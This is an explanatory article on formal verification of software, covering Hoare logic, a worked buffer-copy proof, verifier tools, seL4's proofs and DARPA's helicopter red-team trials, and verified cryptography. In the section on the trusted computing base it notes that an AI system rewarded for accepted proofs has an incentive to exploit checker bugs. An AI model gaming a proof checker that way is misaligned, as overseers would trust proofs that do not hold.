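# Formal verification of security-critical software, the shortage of usable tools, and the software around AI model weights

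## What a machine-checked proof of a program shows

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design has a stated property, with a computer checking each step of the proof. The property can be as modest as memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not touch, or as ambitious as a compiler always producing machine code that behaves the same as the source code. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea to a 1949 article by Alan Turing and later ones by Robert Floyd (1967) and C. A. R. Hoare (1969). For decades few people outside research used formal verification, because the proofs took so much labour. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2026 AI systems began to write such proofs for existing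 software.

Proofs that take less work to produce could help protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. Protecting them from theft depends mostly on ordinary software, and Anthropic wrote in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that most software is full of bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit. The proofs would be about this ordinary software, not about what a neural network will do.

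### Some inputs or all of them

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. In *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test a single instruction, multiplication, on every possible input. His university's computer multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and it could do about 2¹⁴ per second. Trying them all would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or some 30,000 years. He concluded, in a much-quoted line, that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for functions with only a few possible inputs, because a tester can try them all.

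A proof can cover every input without trying each one because it treats the inputs as unknowns, as school algebra does to show that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². But it covers every case only within a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the program, the language or the machine. Even whole-number arithmetic needs a model, because when a sum exceeds the largest number a computer can hold, the machine might stop, stay at the largest number or wrap round to zero. A proof that relies on one of these behaviours may not hold on a machine with another.

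Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a tool could go through all its states, though Dijkstra's multiplier gives an idea of how long that would take. Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, but it means that every general tool rejects some correct programs, misses some faults, sometimes runs without end, or needs help from a person.

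### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A specification is the precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. For a piece of code it usually has two parts. The precondition is what must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition is what must hold when it finishes. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote the combination as P{Q}R. The usual notation today is

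{P} C {Q}

and it means: if P is true when the command C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. So {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is a true statement about a one-line program.

A triple requires Q to hold only if C finishes, so a program that loops for ever satisfies every such triple, as Hoare himself pointed out. Some later tools also prove that code terminates. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, does this except for loops that the programmer has exempted.

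Hoare gave a rule for each kind of command. For an assignment the rule works backwards: to have x ≥ 1 after x := x + 1, put x + 1 in place of x in the condition, which gives x + 1 ≥ 1, or x ≥ 0, as what must hold before. For two commands in a row, the postcondition of one serves as the precondition of the next. Loops are harder, since nobody knows in advance how many times the body will run. They need an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. With I for the invariant, B for the loop's test and S for its body, the rule is:

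if {I ∧ B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}

(∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".) Checking one arbitrary pass covers any number of passes, but somebody has to find I.

### A loop that copies bytes

Suppose a program must copy n bytes from a source, src, into a buffer, dst, which has room for cap bytes at positions 0 to cap − 1.

```
i := 0
while i < n do
    dst[i] := src[i]
    i := i + 1
```

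The precondition is 0 ≤ n ≤ cap. The source must also hold at least n bytes, or the reads would go astray; assume that it does. For memory safety, every write must then land inside the buffer, which is to say that 0 ≤ i < cap whenever the third line runs. The invariant that does the job is 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and the proof goes like this:

1. Before the first pass i is 0, and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n follows from the precondition.
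2. At the write, the loop's test has just succeeded, so i < n. The precondition gives n ≤ cap, and neither n nor cap ever changes. From i < n and n ≤ cap it follows that i < cap. The invariant gives 0 ≤ i, so the write is safe.
3. Both i and n are whole numbers, so i < n means i + 1 ≤ n. The invariant therefore still holds after the last line has raised i by one. (This also rules out wrapping round to zero, since i never passes n.)
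4. The loop stops when i < n is false. Together with i ≤ n, that leaves i = n.

The loop must also stop, because n − i shrinks by one on each pass and cannot fall below zero. The proof doesn't depend on particular values, so the same few lines cover a buffer of 8 bytes or 8 billion.

If the loop test were i ≤ n, a very common mistake, then at the write we would know only that i ≤ n and n ≤ cap, which gives i ≤ cap. The proof needs i < cap, so it fails at step 2, and the failure points to the bad case, i = n = cap. With n = cap = 8, the valid positions are 0 to 7, but the loop runs for i = 0 to 8 and makes nine writes, the last one byte past the end. A test with n = 5 and cap = 8 would make six writes, all inside the buffer. Only a test with n equal to cap reaches the fault, and even then the stray byte may do no visible harm on that run.

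So far the specification covers safety alone, and that is a weak demand. Replace the whole loop with a line that does nothing. It makes no writes, so none of its writes is out of bounds, and it passes the safety proof at once. To exclude it, the specification needs a postcondition about the data:

for every k with 0 ≤ k < n, dst[k] = src[k]

The proof of the original loop then also needs a stronger invariant, which is that the first i bytes already match. Each pass extends the match by one byte, and at the end i = n.

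Even this specification allows the copy to destroy data. Suppose the two regions overlap in memory, with dst starting one byte after src. The first write overwrites the second byte of src, the next pass copies that changed byte onward, and the first byte ends up repeated throughout both regions. Every dst[k] then equals src[k], so the postcondition holds even though the original data is lost. A better specification compares dst with the values that src held at the start, or forbids overlap in the precondition.

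### True theorems about the wrong thing

Such gaps occur in practice. HAMR is a toolchain that translates contracts for a system's components into contracts for a verifier. Its documentation, in *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, warns that an incorrect or incomplete contract verifies just as cleanly as a correct one. Another example is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and proved. A main theorem about it is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data under a gigabyte. This is useful to know, but the theorem alone would also hold for a pair of functions that returned the data without compressing it.

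A theorem is also useless if its precondition can never be true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a firm that does verification work, recount an example in *The proof is in the spec*. Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator's formal version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the precondition is never true and the false statement becomes provable.

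Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification fits its purpose is no longer a directly technical question, because the purpose lies outside the program. That seems right about the final judgement, but technical work can do a lot to inform it. For example, HAMR's documentation recommends running concrete test cases against the contracts, and a reviewer can check whether a function that does nothing would satisfy the specification.

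### Refinement

The model of a program can be wrong, just as the specification can. A person or AI system that reads a program and writes a model of it by hand may leave out an error path, and a proof about the model will still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a formal description of how Etcd, a distributed database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned roughly the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's implementation. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code.

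Refinement closes this gap. It is a proof that everything a lower-level program can do is allowed by a higher-level description. For the copy routine, the description could be "afterwards, the first n bytes of dst are what the first n bytes of src were at the start", which leaves the order of copying open. If the regions do not overlap, the loop above refines this description, and so does a routine that moves eight bytes at a time or one that starts from the far end. A proof about a larger program that calls the copy routine can rely on the description alone, and it then holds for all of these versions. Engineers can stack such proofs, from an abstract design down to source code and then to machine code. Dijkstra had already seen that programs that represent their data differently could share a large part of their correctness proofs.

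A refinement proof guarantees only what the specification requires. The specification above does not restrict the contents of positions n to cap − 1, so a routine could fill them with a password from elsewhere in memory and still refine it. For software that guards secrets, the specification has to rule out such leaks explicitly.

When a refinement proof takes too much work, Tolmach and Klaus suggest generating many inputs, running the model and the program on each, and comparing the results. This catches some mistakes in the model with little effort, but like other testing, it can miss mistakes that the chosen inputs don't reveal.

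### Three families of tools

The tools differ in how they divide the work between the user and the machine.

| | Model checkers | Automated verifiers | Proof assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | tools for TLA+, Alloy | Dafny, Verus, F* | Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Isabelle |
| The user supplies | a model of the system and a property | code with preconditions, postconditions and invariants | definitions, a theorem and a proof of it |
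| The machine does | a search through the model's possible states | a translation into formulas, which a solver tries to settle | a check of every step |
| Success establishes | the property in every state searched, often for small sizes only | the annotations, for all inputs | any theorem that the user can state and prove in the tool's logic |
| What must be right | the property, the model's match with the real system, the checker | the specification, every unproved assumption, the translation, the solver, the compiler, the hardware | the theorem's statement and definitions, the logic and any added axioms, the checker; for a running program also the compiler and the hardware |

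A model checker could examine the copy loop for every buffer of up to 8 bytes by following it through all 45 pairs of n and cap with 0 ≤ n ≤ cap ≤ 8. With the faulty test, it would soon print a run that ends in a bad write. With the correct test, it would report no error, but that result would not cover cap = 9. Model checkers are better suited to designs in which several processes act at once, where there are too many possible orderings for a person to work through and mistakes often show up in small configurations. They are limited by the number of states, which multiplies with each new part of the system.

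Automated verifiers work on the code itself. To check the write in the copy loop, such a tool would use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The solver would look for values with 0 ≤ i, i < n, n ≤ cap and i ≥ cap. None exist, so the write is safe. With i ≤ n instead of i < n, the solver would find some, perhaps i = n = cap = 8, and the tool would report an error.

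When a verifier fails, the code or the specification may be wrong, or the solver may just need a hint. The Dafny project's blog gives the example of a loop that finds the integer square root r of N by counting upwards. The program and specification are both correct, but Dafny cannot verify them until the user adds the invariant r·r ≤ N. When Dafny's developers removed all such hints from 326 programs collected from GitHub, 83 failed to verify. Those programs were stand-alone files, so the result is weak evidence about large systems. Solvers also have known limitations. For example, the solver used by Verus, a verifier for Rust, usually cannot find a proof by induction (show a claim for zero, then show that it carries over from each number to the next), so the user writes the induction out as a recursive function.

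A proof assistant requires more work from the user but can prove more. The user defines what programs mean, states a theorem about them and builds the proof with commands that each fill in some of the steps. Researchers used this method to verify CompCert, an optimising C compiler, in about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. By the Dafny blog's count, CompCert's proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler. In return for this work, the part of the proof assistant that has to be correct can be small. Lean has a minimal kernel that only checks finished proofs, so a bug in the commands that help write a proof cannot make a false theorem pass. It also doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concludes that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker will reject any nonsense they produce, and getting an invalid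 proof past it is "virtually impossible".

### The trusted computing base

A proof's trusted computing base is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold in reality. Hoare imagined that people would one day prove the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, and could then predict results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Actual proofs cover less than that.

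Kleppmann's "virtually impossible" needs some qualification because of a bug in Lean's kernel, which Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. Nobody is likely to hit such a bug by accident, but an AI system that is rewarded when a proof is accepted has an incentive to exploit one. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. The usual remedy is to check the proof again with a separately written kernel, and Lean's developers (2026) list several. One of these, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but it had a different one that an attacker could have exploited in the same proof.

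Users can also enlarge the trusted base, usually for speed or convenience. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* lists several ways to accept a statement without proof, and the result is then only as reliable as those statements. Lean has an option that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a proof step. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits used this option in September 2026 to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. For one unusual substring request, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string but the compiled code returned the whole text, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's assumptions did show the extra one. A reader who never ran that command would have seen only the marks that Lean puts beside an accepted theorem.

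A proved program also depends on the software underneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from April 2026, describes an attack on lean-zip, the compression library mentioned above. An AI agent spent a night fuzzing the library, which means running it on automatically generated inputs to look for failures. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To make room for n bytes, the runtime computed 24 + n, and for the largest possible n the sum wrapped round to 23. The program could then read up to n bytes into a buffer of about 23 bytes. This violates the copy loop's precondition, n ≤ cap, and the proofs didn't rule it out because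 they relied on the runtime being correct.

The proved code still has a good record. That record also gives a reason to look below the source language, because a compiled Lean program depends, according to *Trust*, on Lean's compiler, a C compiler and any hand-written replacements for Lean functions. Binary-level verification removes the compilers from the trusted base by proving properties of the finished machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for working at that level, along with the freedom to handle programs from many languages. The proof then depends on a formal model of the processor's instructions instead, and Leip notes that the widely used x86 instruction set is notably harder to model than a newer design such as RISC-V.

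## The seL4 operating system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, and every other program on the machine depends on it. seL4 was the first general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. Its developers later proved security properties and extended the proofs to the machine code. They also published how much work the verification took, so people who want to know how much effort verification requires often start with seL4.

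### Isolation between programs

A kernel keeps programs apart mainly by controlling which memory each one can reach. Each program has a table of the memory it can use, and only the kernel may change that table. The processor checks this table for every address the program uses, so the program can't reach memory that isn't listed. But if a kernel bug lets a program edit its own table, that program can reach everything on the machine, including the memory of programs proved correct.

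Most operating systems run device drivers, file systems and networking inside the kernel. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) writes that mainstream systems have tens of millions of lines of code and estimates that they contain thousands of faults. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full privileges and leaves the rest to ordinary programs, so an attacker who takes over a network driver does not yet control the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, seL4 has between 10,000 and 16,000 lines of code, depending on the processor. It provides threads, address spaces, messages between programs and little else.

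In seL4, a program can refer to things outside itself only through capabilities. A capability is an entry in a table kept by the kernel, and it combines a reference with a set of rights. If component A holds a capability to send on a channel and component B holds one to receive from it, A can change B's message buffer and the state of B's waiting thread, but nothing else in B. Similarly, the kernel gives all free memory to the first program after start-up, and from then on a program must supply the memory for any new thread or page table it creates. One program therefore can't use up the kernel's memory at the expense of the others.

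### The proof of 2009

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail, all defined in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, illustrates how the levels differ.

- The abstract specification (4,900 lines) states what each operation does, down to the binary format of its arguments, but leaves the method open. Its scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or else the idle thread.
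- The executable specification (13,000 lines) fixes the algorithms and data structures. Its scheduler searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first thread that is ready.
- The C code (8,700 lines, or 15,000 after translation into Isabelle) adds pointers, packed bits and other details that make the kernel fast.

The team first wrote the executable specification in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. Developers could run the Haskell version on simulated hardware to try out design changes before writing the C code. A mistake in this translation would do no harm, because the proof is about the Isabelle definitions and the Haskell program never ships. The C code does ship, so its translation into Isabelle has to be right.

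Refinement proofs connect the levels. They start from a relation R that holds when a state s of the more detailed kernel corresponds to a state σ of the more abstract one. The team then had to show, for every kind of step:

if R(σ, s) holds and the detailed kernel can go from s to s′, then the abstract kernel can go from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the two kernels start in corresponding states, their states continue to correspond however long they run. For example, if the executable scheduler picks thread 7 after checking that it is ready, the abstract scheduler can pick thread 7 too, because it may pick any ready thread. The team used this method to prove that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

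The abstract specification lets the scheduler choose the idle thread at any time, so a kernel that never ran a single program would satisfy that part of it. The executable specification rules out such a kernel because it sets the priority rule, which the C code must also follow.

The model allows user programs to change anything within their reach in any way, so the theorem covers hostile programs as well as buggy ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, no system call can crash the kernel, make it loop forever or overflow one of its buffers.

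Most of the work went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, and they took 80% of the effort in the first refinement step. Some of them justify a shortcut that the kernel takes when it reuses memory. Suppose a program gives back a region of memory and the kernel turns it into a page table. If an old reference into the region survived, somebody could use it to edit the page table. Searching the whole system for such references would be slow, so the kernel checks only whether the region's capability has any children in a tree that records which capability came from which. In simplified form, the argument that this check is enough goes as follows:

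1. Any capability to an object inside the region is a descendant of the region's own capability. If the region's capability has no children, no capabilities to such objects exist.
2. Every object that holds references to other objects has at least one capability pointing to it. The objects in the region have none, so they hold no references.
3. If an object x refers to an object y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x, directly or indirectly. The objects in the region hold no references, so nothing refers to them.

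Every kernel operation has to preserve all these invariants, including operations that have nothing to do with memory reuse.

The developers also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. It runs on one processor core with interrupts mostly off, and it checks for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points. The C code avoids `goto`, calls through function pointers, and pointers to local variables. These restrictions had little effect on speed. An optimised fast path sent a message in 224 processor cycles, while hand-written assembly code in a comparable kernel took 206. The team had not yet verified this fast path in 2009 but did so later.

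### Effort and bugs

On 29 July 2009 the team removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof, as the seL4 Foundation recounts. By then the proof had 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. About 165,000 of these belonged to the two refinement steps, which makes 19 per line. The rest were mostly libraries and generated proofs. The effort divides up like this:

| Work | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines of C |
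|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell version | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Proofs specific to seL4 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Proof tools, libraries and models of the languages | 9 | 1.0 |
| All proof work | 20 | 2.3 |
| The team's forecast for proving another, similar kernel | 6 | 0.7 |

Kleppmann converts the 20 person-years into half a working day for every line of C. Such rates can't simply be multiplied by the size of a larger program, because Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's length. A specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work, unless the program divides into parts that people can verify separately. Kernels are hard to divide this way because their parts depend on one another. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, give this as one reason why seL4 took much more effort than the compiler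 CompCert. Another is that a compiler's correctness is easy to state (the output must behave like the source), while stating a kernel's takes thousands of lines. They also list a smaller research hypervisor, a program that keeps virtual machines on one computer apart, with 2,000 lines of code. Its proof took 18,500 lines and one person-year, or about 9 lines of proof per line of code and half a person-year per thousand lines of code.

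Student projects and work on a version for x86 processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification uncovered another 144. Many were typos, misreadings of the specification or changes made in one place but not in another. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one piece of code compared the result with zero. Many of these simple mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

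The counts of 16 and 144 don't show how well testing would have done with the same budget, since nobody spent 20 person-years on testing. But they also leave out the mistakes the team found earlier, in the design. The first refinement step led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, and about half of these fixed bugs, such as missing checks on user input. Heiser (2009) put the total at about 460 bugs across specification, design and code.

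### Security, machine code and what the proofs assume

A specification can itself allow leaks, as the copy routine's did, so the team proved further theorems about the kernel's specification. Because of refinement, these theorems also hold for the C code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain the two main ones in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The integrity theorem (2011) states that a component can change only the data that an access policy allows it to change. The policy lists who may read, write or send to whom, and a companion theorem states that components never gain more rights than the policy gives them. The confidentiality theorem (2013) states that a component cannot learn anything about another without permission, even indirectly, such as by observing changes in the kernel's stored data.

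The original proof assumed that GCC, a compiler of several hundred thousand lines, compiled the kernel correctly and followed the same interpretation of the C standard as the team. For a 2013 result, the team built separate tools that prove the compiled machine code behaves as the formal model of the C code requires, without verifying GCC itself. A compiler bug that affected the kernel would make this proof fail.

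| Theorem | Conditions | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| The C code follows the specification | One core; correct compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware | Whether the specification is what users need |
| Integrity | As above; the system's set-up matches the policy | Devices that write to memory directly |
| Confidentiality | As above, with stricter limits on the set-up; holds between the scheduler's security domains, not between any two threads | Information that leaks through timing |
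| The machine code follows the C model | A correct formal model of the processor's instructions | Assembly code and boot code |

In 2009 the kernel had about 1,200 lines of boot code and about 600 lines of assembly code. The team also relied on ordinary testing for the instructions that clear the processor's caches.

Many devices, including network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor's tables. The kernel proof assumes this feature is off. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4*, anyone who turns it on has to trust the device and its driver not to overwrite the kernel. Many processors have an IOMMU, a unit that can restrict devices' access to memory, but no verified build takes it into account.

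Timing is a more basic limit. A program can time its own memory accesses and sometimes infer what another program has just done, because the two share a cache. The formal models of the processor don't represent time, so no theorem based on them can rule out such a leak. Heiser adds that the proofs mean nothing if the chip departs from its specification or if an attacker can make it misbehave. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

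Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification. In that time, the developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code that the verified builds rely on, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in builds without proofs, such as those for multiple cores and for virtual machines on 64-bit x86. The Foundation is not a neutral source because it promotes seL4, but it does disclose where these defects occurred.

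### The helicopter trials

Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested whether verified software could protect vehicles from hackers. The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), used a small quadcopter for research and then Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

DARPA first gave a "red team" of professional penetration testers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team made the quadcopter ignore its operator in mid-flight, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

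The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the camera. The mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, so a break-in anywhere exposed all of it. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages, first putting all of Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself but let them split the system into parts. They then moved critical functions, such as communication with the ground, out of Linux into separate components, and rewrote many of them in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine, where everyone expected it to have vulnerabilities. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like seL4's, because its hardware required it. The team considered this acceptable because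 the mission computer isolated the flight computer from the outside world.

After the rebuild, the red team again had six weeks, with access to the designs, source code and compiled programs. They had also sat in on design meetings, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. When they couldn't break in remotely, DARPA simulated a successful attack on the camera software by giving them administrator rights inside the Linux virtual machine, where they could run any code they liked. In one test, they wrecked the camera application while the quadcopter was in flight, but they never got out of the virtual machine or disturbed the flight.

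The helicopter faced two more attacks in the air. In one, the red team exploited the USB drive that stores flight data by plugging in a device with a virus, which tried to spread from the data logger to the rest of the mission software. The other used doctored camera software. The camera can guide the aircraft, for example into an orbit around a point on the ground, as Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains. The doctored software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed. DARPA's *HACMS* describes the agency as willing to risk the lives of the two test pilots on board, which somewhat overstates the danger, since a safety pilot could override the autonomous system.

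The red team's final report found "no memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises" in the verified components. It described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack". Pike (2016), one of the engineers, wrote that the red team "mostly" found no vulnerabilities. Hardware attacks and radio jamming were out of scope.

These results are weaker evidence about the proof than they seem, because the helicopter very probably flew a version of seL4 that the proof did not cover. The original mission computer had an x86 processor. When somebody asked on the seL4 mailing list in March 2016 whether software existed for running virtual machines on seL4 on x86, Gernot Heiser (2016) replied that the helicopter was flying exactly that. But Klein, Andronick and colleagues list current proofs only for 32-bit Arm processors, and even the x86 build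 that has a proof today leaves out support for virtual machines. DARPA wrote in a case study that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. That is wrong for the helicopter unless the team changed the processor before the final flights. The quadcopter had an Arm processor and its kernel was closer to the proved version, but that kernel later received real-time extensions, and the real-time version of seL4 still has no complete proof.

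The trials could not have confirmed the proof even if the kernel had been fully proved, because six weeks of failed attacks can't show that no attack exists. The rebuild also added authentication, replaced unsafe code and split up the software. DARPA did not try the same design on an unverified microkernel, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the proof.

The trials were better evidence about the proof's assumptions. A wrong setting or a badly written component alongside the kernel could have let the attackers in even if every theorem held, and skilled people with the source code failed to find such a gap. The trials also showed that engineers without training in formal methods could rebuild an existing aircraft around seL4, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew. In 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference, where nobody broke into it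 either.

### seL4 in 2026

The proofs differ by processor. The table combines *Verified Configurations*, from the seL4 Foundation, with *The seL4 verification project*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. A dash means neither source lists a proof.

| Processor | C code | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved | proved | separate build, with the C proof only |
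| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved | proved | — |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | in progress | in progress | — | included in the C proof |
| 64-bit x86 | proved, without the fast path | — | — | — | — |

All these proofs are for a single core. Work is under way on a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. In March 2026 Heiser expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm by the middle of the year and the proof of the real-time version in 2027. These gaps matter most for servers, which usually have many cores, often use x86 processors and commonly run virtual machines.

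The seL4 Foundation maintains the versions of the kernel for different processors, and a company, Proofcraft, does much of the proof work. What gets proved depends partly on funding. In one roadmap, Proofcraft had funding to prove the invariants of the 64-bit Arm version but was still seeking it for both refinement steps. seL4 runs on about 30 hardware platforms, and each needs its own check. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) describes work to extend the proofs to more of them, supported by DARPA's later PROVERS programme.

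The proofs have grown to well over a million lines, and a change to the kernel can break any of them. The most detailed figures on what this costs are still those from 2009:

- A local optimisation took little work, roughly in proportion to its size.
- A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove.
- Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to design and write, and one and a half to two person-years to prove.
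- A new kind of single-use capability changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to prove, or 17% of the original proof effort.

The new capability took so much work to verify because programs create and delete it at runtime, which broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. The amount of changed code therefore doesn't reliably predict how much work a new proof will take. The Foundation still describes verification as slower than software development, which is why new features tend to arrive long before their proofs.

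Several products use seL4. The Chinese carmaker NIO has built it into electric cars since the ONVO L60 in 2024. Heiser also lists military drones, unspecified national security systems, an air-to-ground communication system, and a hypervisor for private network services. The proofs apply only to the builds in the table, and only under the proofs' assumptions, so anyone who relies on such a product needs to know which build it contains.

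Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it comes without a file system, networking or most device drivers. Most successful users so far either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Ready-made systems built on seL4 have begun to make it easier to use. One of them, LionsOS, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines of code each. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. The kernel isolates the components from one another, so people can verify each one separately, and early experiments suggest that automated verifiers can handle components this small.

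## Verified cryptographic code and the bugs found after proof

In September 2017, Mozilla announced that it had added a verified routine to the test version of its Firefox browser (Mozilla, 2017). The routine computes Curve25519, an algorithm that two computers use to agree on a secret key over an open network. It came from HACL*, a cryptographic library that researchers wrote and verified in the language F*. Firefox users got the new code in an ordinary update and had no reason to notice it, whereas anyone who wants seL4's guarantees has to build a system around the kernel.

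Firefox's security library, NSS, took three more batches of HACL* code over its next few versions, according to MozillaWiki's *Security/CryptoEngineering/HACL*. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) lists the Linux kernel, Python, the WireGuard VPN, the mbedTLS library and the Tezos blockchain among the other users of its verified cryptography. CPython, the standard version of Python, uses HACL* code in its hashing module and falls back on it to authenticate messages when OpenSSL, the usual library for this, is missing. A newer verified library, libcrux, includes ML-KEM, a key-exchange algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers. The messaging app Signal uses libcrux and has roughly 40 million daily users, according to *Roughly one in twelve*.

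### Why cryptography suits proof

Ahman and colleagues (2026), looking back on Project Everest, give several reasons for verifying cryptographic code. Cryptographic routines have short mathematical definitions, and their code is small enough for the available tools. They also limit the speed of the programs that use them, so engineers optimise them heavily. A tiny mistake in the optimised code can break the security of everything built on it.

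The loops are usually bounded too, which *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024) gives as the reason tools can automate so much of the work. For example, the standard hash function SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of some data, mixes each 64-byte block in exactly 64 rounds, so a tool can follow every round without an invariant from the user.

A published standard also specifies the output for every input, so a verified routine that follows the standard can replace an unverified one without any change to the programs that call it. Project Everest set out in 2016 to verify all the software behind secure web connections, including TLS, the protocol that encrypts them. Its cryptographic routines came into wide use, but the team never finished the proof of the TLS handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. The team concluded that components people can adopt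 one at a time are a good path to deployment, while large replacements need too much integration work.

### From a definition to C code

*HACL\** (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) lists 11 security advisories for OpenSSL's core cryptographic routines since 2016. Six concerned memory safety, three timing leaks, and two incorrect arithmetic. The HACL\* library has proofs against all three kinds of fault.

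For each algorithm, the team wrote a short specification in F* from the published standard. They then wrote a fast implementation in Low*, a part of F* that resembles C, and F* checked it against the specification using an SMT solver. A tool called KreMLin (now KaRaMeL) removed the proofs and translated the rest into readable C.

Poly1305, which computes a tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message, is a good example. It works with whole numbers modulo p = 2¹³⁰ − 5, and the specification of addition is a single line:

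fadd(x, y) = (x + y) mod p

Processors mostly handle 64 bits at a time, so the fast code splits each number into three pieces of 44, 44 and 42 bits and keeps each piece in its own 64-bit word. The three words a₀, a₁ and a₂ stand for the number

eval(a) = (a₀ + 2⁴⁴·a₁ + 2⁸⁸·a₂) mod p

To add b to a, the code adds each word of b to the matching word of a and ignores carries. This works because each word has at least 20 spare bits, and the carrying can wait. F* checks the following statement, in which a′ is the new content of a:

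if none of the sums aᵢ + bᵢ overflows its word, then eval(a′) = fadd(eval(a), eval(b))

The two arrays must also not overlap in memory, a condition that the copy routine in the first section lacked. Any code that calls this function must prove that its numbers still have enough room. Programmers sometimes forget a carry in handwritten code, and random tests easily miss the mistake because few inputs trigger it.

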